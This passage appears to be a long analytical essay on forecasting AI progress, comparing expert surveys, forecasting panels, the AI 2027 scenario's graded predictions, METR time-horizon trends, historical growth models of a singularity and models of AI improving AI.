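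Nobody knows why the answers differ so much. Before giving a date for all occupations, participants gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, despite instructions not to. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

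A smaller change of wording also mattered. Half the participants gave the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 or 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw answers, participants asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years ahead, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

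The published date of 2047 gives both wordings equal weight. Using only one would have given about 2040 or about 2057, depending on the wording. Adamczewski also combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and took the median of the individual curves instead of their average. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is unsure whether the median is better than the average. Still, the same survey can support 2047 or 2073 depending on choices that most readers never see. He also found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the much later one for occupations.

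The researchers agreed less than either date suggests. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied, as geologists' views on continental drift had. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Yet when asked how much they disagreed with a typical colleague about the date, only 10% of participants said "a lot".

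Other methods gave earlier dates. According to the 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power were in the 2030s. None of these forecasts of general ability can be checked yet. The surveys' questions about particular tasks are more useful for judging accuracy, because AI has already done some of those tasks.

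### A Millennium problem, 28 years early

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the one researchers thought was furthest away was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. They expected it to take 27 years, or until about 2050. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the December 2024 survey had over 1,000 participants, whose median date for such a solution was about 2054.

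In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median of 2054 allows for an earlier solution, so how wrong the researchers were depends on the probability they gave to the first two years. If they thought a solution was equally likely in each year until it happened, a median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026. That forecast was badly wrong, though less so than a forecast of 0%. Todd did little better. In 2025 he gave a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86.

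His explanation is useful because many specialists probably reasoned the same way. AI was improving quickly on hard problems with known answers, but he thought there might be a large gap between solving them and having a new idea. This resembles Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between steady work and insight. In mathematics, more steady work on AI systems also produced the insights. Anyone who ignored the distinction and extended the trend in test scores would have been less surprised.

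### A panel that answers every month

Participants in a survey about 2047 get no feedback for decades. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, began a three-year project with questions that resolve sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

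The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, reports that 7.8% of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%. This is evidence against the common idea that economists are sceptical and company employees enthusiastic, but individuals within each group disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

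In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of AGI before 2100 as 80%. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

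These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is roughly 60%. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an earlier date, 2047, for HLMI, even though HLMI is harder to achieve because it includes physical work. The experts on the panel come from more fields than the researchers in the survey, and the questions differ, so it is unclear which group expects faster progress.

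The institute also asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than asking directly whether it would exist. Questions about what other people will say are a practical way to settle vague matters, but they are easy to misreport, and the institute misreported one in 2025. In the fastest of its three scenarios for 2030, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. The institute's first report said that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

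In fact, the experts had estimated what percentage of panelists in 2030 would pick the fast scenario as closest to reality, which is a share of votes and not a probability. Someone may expect a candidate to get 45% of the vote in a two-way race and give that candidate only a 5% chance of winning. Also, a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true. Readers explained the mistake in comments on the announcement, and the institute changed both the announcement and the report. The institute never asked for a probability, and nobody can work one out from the answers.

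### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

Several of the panel's forecasts of AI's abilities were out of date almost immediately. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the round closing. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier systems had already solved three between them, so the improvement was smaller than it looks, though it still came almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

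The same thing happened in the spring with time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best AI then had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

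FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would have more or less mastered it by the end of 2030. The best AI score on it in September 2026 was 94%.

Todd, who sits on the panel, had been bolder than most but still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. He gives two reasons for guessing low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a similar correction, but here the faster trend continued. He had also misread low scores. On tests like these, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be about to rise quickly.

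Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The panel twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the date experts expected.

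### Which groups came closest

Todd compared forecasts from different groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting for this, since what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

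The experts' lead over superforecasters matches the result of the 2022 tournament, but Todd's comparison is less rigorous. He chose the questions himself, and he had argued publicly in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. The comparison also covers a single period of unusually fast progress, which favored anyone who habitually forecasts fast progress, and the ranking would have reversed if progress had slowed.

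People who were convinced that AI would advance quickly did well on some questions and badly on others. At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest invited readers to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
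|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks in the table, because OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey, and some participants probably knew this. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off. Many of the participants who explained their Cybench answers had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend.

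The participants were worse at predicting effects outside the tests. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap, but many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when about 0.6% did.

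They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised three of them, and the median forecasts for those increases had been 60%, 65% and 30%. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where participants hadn't expected AI to be much help to people with only basic training.

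People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were no more accurate in their one-year forecasts than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on one-year forecasts was of little help in judging who was right about when HLMI would arrive, partly because people disagree about whether high test scores mean that AI will soon replace workers.

### Grading AI 2027

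*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is the most detailed inside-view forecast with a graded record. It describes a scenario, in places month by month, in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. It also includes numerical forecasts that readers can check.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace predicted in the story. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a development that the story places a year after its start would take about 18 months. By July 2026, more data had raised the figure to about 75%, which shortens that time to 16 months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations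 but struggle to attract widespread use.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose to 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI was also speeding up programmers at AI companies less than *AI 2027* had predicted, mostly because it had overestimated the starting point. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted in 2025, and the gap later grew. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

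The grades for *AI 2027* are self-assessed, and the result depends on how the predictions are combined. The self-assessment averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75% for 2025, with a median of 84%. The time-horizon grade also depends on which trajectory is used, because the graph published with the story contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace the model actually implied. Even if progress was a third slower than *AI 2027* predicted, its forecast was much better than that of the researchers who expected the mathematics to take until 2054. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

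A good record over 18 months doesn't settle whether the later, dramatic part of the story is right. The forecasters' own dates have moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group changed its dates again in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. In August the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

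Good forecasters change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but outsiders can't properly check this evidence. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How long a task AI can finish

Time horizons have become the closest thing AI has to a price record, and forecasters rely on them heavily. METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, most of them in software, and times the people. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 the best systems had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026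 the best public systems reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days, though an AI may finish them much sooner. If the horizon kept doubling at the same pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after another 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. This extrapolation has the weaknesses of any trend model, and the record behind it is short. The horizon rose from one hour to 27 in less than two years, and METR changed the tasks during that time.

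It is also unclear what a given horizon would mean for jobs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which horizon would let an AI company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo had earlier lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, at 80% success, because a new model impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so this inside-view judgement alone makes the date in his trend forecast about six months earlier.

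AI does worse at work that is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so rapid gains there may not carry over to choosing a research direction. But specialists made a similar distinction between known problems and new mathematics, and it held for less than two years.

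### What the boldest forecasters got wrong

Some people expected too much. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as wrong, along with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and one by Geoffrey Hinton that it would make radiologists obsolete. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was right. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

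Several of the failed forecasts were that AI would replace people or take over a large share of their work, which depends on employers, customers and regulators as well as on what a machine can do, whereas the Olympiad prediction depended only on what the machine could do. Hinton was too early about radiologists in much the same way that the climate experts were too early about hydrogen.

Forecasters who expected the economy to change slowly have so far been right. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and by October 2026 AI had had no large effects on GDP or employment. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. The panel's median expert expects a milder effect, with white-collar employment growing by 2% by 2030 instead of the 6.8% implied by the earlier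 trend.

AI use is growing quickly from a small base. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, so that revenue is still less than 0.1% of it.

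## What the history of economic growth says about a singularity

Scholars have estimated world economic output back to the Stone Age, a far longer record than the few years of revenue data from AI companies. Growth has sped up over that span. The earliest doublings of output probably took thousands of years, while output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Robin Hanson and David Roodman have each extrapolated this acceleration to ask whether growth could jump again. Both largely ignore how AI works, so their forecasts are outside views of a singularity.

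### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into eras, or "modes". Within each era, output doubles at regular intervals. Hanson chose the doubling times and dates that best fitted 54 estimates of past output. For comparison, he added an earlier era of animal evolution, when the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

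| Era | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date for industry is so late because Hanson modelled that transition as very gradual, and the date marks the year when the new kind of growth contributes as much to output as the old kind. The switch to farming was sharper, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas industry gave farmers better tools.

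Hanson forecast the next era by assuming that its speed-up would match one of the previous three. Dividing 6.3 years by 144, 152 or 246 gives a doubling time of roughly one to two weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several million times larger in a year.

The timing is much less clear. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of the economy as the hunting or farming era had, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had already passed when Hanson revised the paper. A different way of counting doublings gave 2067 or 2075. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the next era to begin within a century or so and the economy to then double every month or faster.

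A range of one to two weeks greatly understates the uncertainty. Hanson also tried a simpler model, the sum of four exponential curves, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Its forecasts for the next doubling time ran from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years.

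Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The simpler model predicted 35-fold growth, while the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold, because its fit put the takeover by industry about forty years later than the full data suggested. The preferred model has since overestimated growth. When two eras contribute equally, it sets growth at the average of their two rates, which implies about 5.5% a year around 2020, but output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

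### Roodman's accelerating curve

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) replaced the separate eras with one rule, that a larger economy grows faster. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether the pattern of past growth could help predict future growth.

The rule has a basis in economics. If a society doubles its workers, factories and skills, it can produce twice as much. If it also doubles its technology, meaning its knowledge of how to use those things, it can produce four times as much, because everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a factory. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment it has two of each input and produces four units of output. It can now invest four times as much, which takes each input from two to six.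 Technology and the other inputs have all tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

In its simplest form, the rule is:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55), and each doubling takes only 68.3% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4. Even an endless series of these doublings fits into a limited time:

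20 × (1 + 0.683 + 0.683² + …) = 20 / (1 − 0.683) ≈ 63 years

Output therefore becomes infinite after 63 years. Von Foerster's failed forecast of an infinite population came from the same equation.

Roodman added random shocks, so that in some simulated histories a plague or a war delays growth by centuries. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, his technical paper, fits the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. The 95% range is 16 years either side, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Like Kelvin's range for the age of the Earth, these figures assume the model has the right form.

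Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. New ideas take time to spread, the economy needs energy and materials, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could soar or crash. If it soars, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

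He also points out that conventional models produce steady growth only because their builders assume it. Robert Solow's standard model, from the 1950s, assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how much a society spends on research. When Roodman let output fund research as it funds factories, growth almost never settled at a constant rate. This is a good reply to the claim that accelerating growth contradicts economics, but it doesn't show that growth will accelerate, because a model can leave out whatever has kept growth steady.

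### Few transitions and doubtful data

Hanson's forecast depends on three speed-ups, one of which starts from the size of animal brains. Three cases can't establish a rule, especially when two models fitted to the same data produce such different results. Roodman's method seems to avoid this problem because it uses every estimate of past output and treats farming and industry as fluctuations in one long rise.

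The industrial revolution was too large to be an ordinary fluctuation around the smooth curve in Roodman's growth model. For 1820, 1870 and 1913, he fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its simulations with actual world output. Output was above at least 90% of the simulations each time, and he concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern. If so, his curve partly reflects one unusual event, which again leaves few cases to generalize from.

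The oldest figures are also very rough. Population estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population, even though historians think Europeans grew richer after the Black Death killed many of them. One of Hanson's sources put the human population at half a million around 750,000 BC, but Roodman multiplied that source's own figures for land area and people per square kilometre and got nearly ten million.

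Roodman tested how much such errors matter by raising all his figures, the oldest by a factor of 2.7 and recent ones hardly at all, and then lowering them in the same way. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This suggests that ancient data are not the main weakness, but the test is not conclusive, because a model can adjust more easily to errors that all run in one direction than to a mixture.

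Other choices changed the date more. It ranged from 2041 to 2060 depending on whether he included data from before 10,000 BC and whether he used annual or once-a-decade figures after 1950. When he fitted the same model to population instead of output, the date moved to 2175.

### The slowdown since 1960

With data only up to 2000, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years moved it to 2047, so the forecast date receded by 16 years in 19. The reason is that growth has been slower than the model expects. On the smooth version of his curve, the growth rate in any year is:

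growth rate = 1 / (B × years left until infinity)

If output reaches infinity in 2047, this gives annual growth of 6.5% for 2019 and 8.7% for 2026. World output has been growing at roughly 3% a year. The model has overestimated growth for decades, and the gap has widened since 1960.

A change in population growth probably explains much of this. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Richer families now have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to more people, and world population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change, combined with the theory Roodman used, can explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries.

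Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that nobody can tell yet whether this one is permanent. That is true, but his model treats random variation in growth as independent from one period to the next. A commenter in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that slow periods tend to persist, and guesses that allowing for this would delay the predicted singularity by at least 20 to 40 years.

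Some economists think even steady percentage growth is too optimistic. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly fixed amount each year. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. But in Philippon's history, the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his model is evidence against smooth acceleration but doesn't rule out another jump.

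### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs that an economic singularity was approaching, rather than extrapolating growth itself. In his model, businesses combine human labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps improving. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper. Eventually the economy consists almost entirely of machines producing more machines, and growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows.

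In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let capital improve by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of national income passed 80%. He then checked American data, most of it ending around 2015, for six signs of a singularity.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
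|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Failed: much slower since 1970 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed, but would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Failed: slowly falling |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, but more than a century from dominance |
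| Productivity is speeding up outside information technology, which could reveal gains that official figures miss | Failed |

Three tests failed, one was unclear and two passed weakly, so Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The productivity result is the most persuasive, because a singularity by definition requires faster productivity growth. His dates for the two tests that passed are weaker evidence, because he extrapolated linearly from the early stage of a process that should accelerate according to his own model.

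Nordhaus also expected a singularity to give plenty of warning, but Hanson's model implies that it might not. In Hanson's illustration of the next transition, the new era raises the growth rate by 6% in the first year its effect is noticeable, so growth of 3% becomes about 3.2%. The year before, the effect is less than a fifteenth as large. Within six years of the effect becoming noticeable, the new era has increased output by a larger factor than all of earlier human history did. If transitions happen like this, Nordhaus's tests could keep failing until shortly before a transition.

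Recent productivity figures are hard to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the previous decade. He wants to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, gives about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that output per hour can rise without new technology when firms cut surplus hours after a disruption. Even 2.7% is far below the growth that a singularity would involve.

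Ray Kurzweil had expected a clear break in economic growth by now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checked his growth forecasts and found only two years in which the American economy grew by more than 3.5%: 2004, when a housing bubble was starting, and 2021, when the country was recovering from the pandemic.

### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts are much closer to Nordhaus's conclusion than to Hanson's or Roodman's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The median person in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical forecasts by government agencies and private firms are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so the groups expected some acceleration,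 but nothing like a singularity.

This wasn't because they expected AI to stall. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days. On average, the economists gave these two scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%.

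If the rapid scenario comes true, economists expected annual growth of 3.5%, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. America's economy grew at the forecast pace after the Second World War. At 4% a year, an economy doubles in 18 years, compared with under four years at Nordhaus's threshold.

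Economists thought that machines better than people at most work would add only about one percentage point to their overall growth forecast. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and laws or customs might keep employers from using it. These are sensible reasons to expect delay, but they are less convincing as reasons for growth to still be ordinary twenty years after such machines existed, unless something that people must do remains scarce.

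Informed opinion varies widely in the studies that Karger and colleagues review. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can replace human labour broadly. In the survey, the range of forecasts widened under the rapid scenario, and disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had divided in much the same way.

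### Two ways to count the same past

Outside views of economic growth can disagree because they use different reference classes. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, so someone looking at that record would reasonably expect growth of about 2% to continue. But growth in world output has sped up repeatedly since 10,000 BC, and someone looking at that longer history would reasonably expect another jump.

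The "no change" rule has the better record if each century counts as one test. From about 4900 BC to 1700, someone who predicted that growth in the next century would resemble growth in the last would nearly always have been right. The rule failed badly in the nineteenth century. Economists who cite the historical record against a singularity rely on the same rule, which, in the 2022 tournament, also failed to predict AI's progress.

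The apparent chance of another jump in growth also depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's history has two speed-ups in two million years, the arrivals of farming and industry. At one every million years, the chance of another before 2100 seems negligible. Measured in doublings, the next jump is late, because hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, while industry had already passed 9.2 by 2000.

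Measuring time in doublings of the economy works better than measuring it in calendar years if a larger economy produces more discoveries, but not if the rate of discovery is independent of the economy's size. The historical figures can't settle which measure is better, because that depends on what produces discoveries. If people produce them, slower population growth makes another jump in the growth rate less likely. If machines can do the research, an economy can again turn extra output into extra researchers, as it did when higher output led to a larger population.

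## Models of AI that improves AI, and the objections to them

In 1965 I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good based this argument on a definition and one inference, without any record of past cases. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

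In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) split the argument into steps that critics could attack separately. He argued that machines as intelligent as people will exist within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. Machines more intelligent than people would follow within decades, and within decades of those there would be machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step needs a premise he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

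The time each round of self-improvement takes matters as much as the size of the gain. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. If each takes a year to build, machines become a hundred times as intelligent after about 48 years, which is fast but hardly an explosion. If each designer also works 10% faster than the last, infinitely many generations fit into 11 years.

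Chalmers had little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad fairly objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

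Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead modeled the growth rate of intelligence as the design effort divided by the difficulty of further gains. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low describe plausible but modest improvements. For example, an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library, and it has brought us only limited gains.

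### When each gain speeds the next

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about chip design assumed that problems wouldn't get harder faster than the minds working on them sped up. A model from the economics of research turns that assumption into a number:

dS/dt = c × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems can get out of a fixed stock of computers. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2 to the power 0.6). The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software lowers the percentage growth rate produced by the same research effort by about 30%.

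While people do the research, better software doesn't produce more researchers. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting this into the equation and dividing by S gives:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This is Roodman's rule for the world economy applied to software.

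| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.11 times |
| Second doubling, if the first takes 4 months | 3.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 2 months | 11 months |

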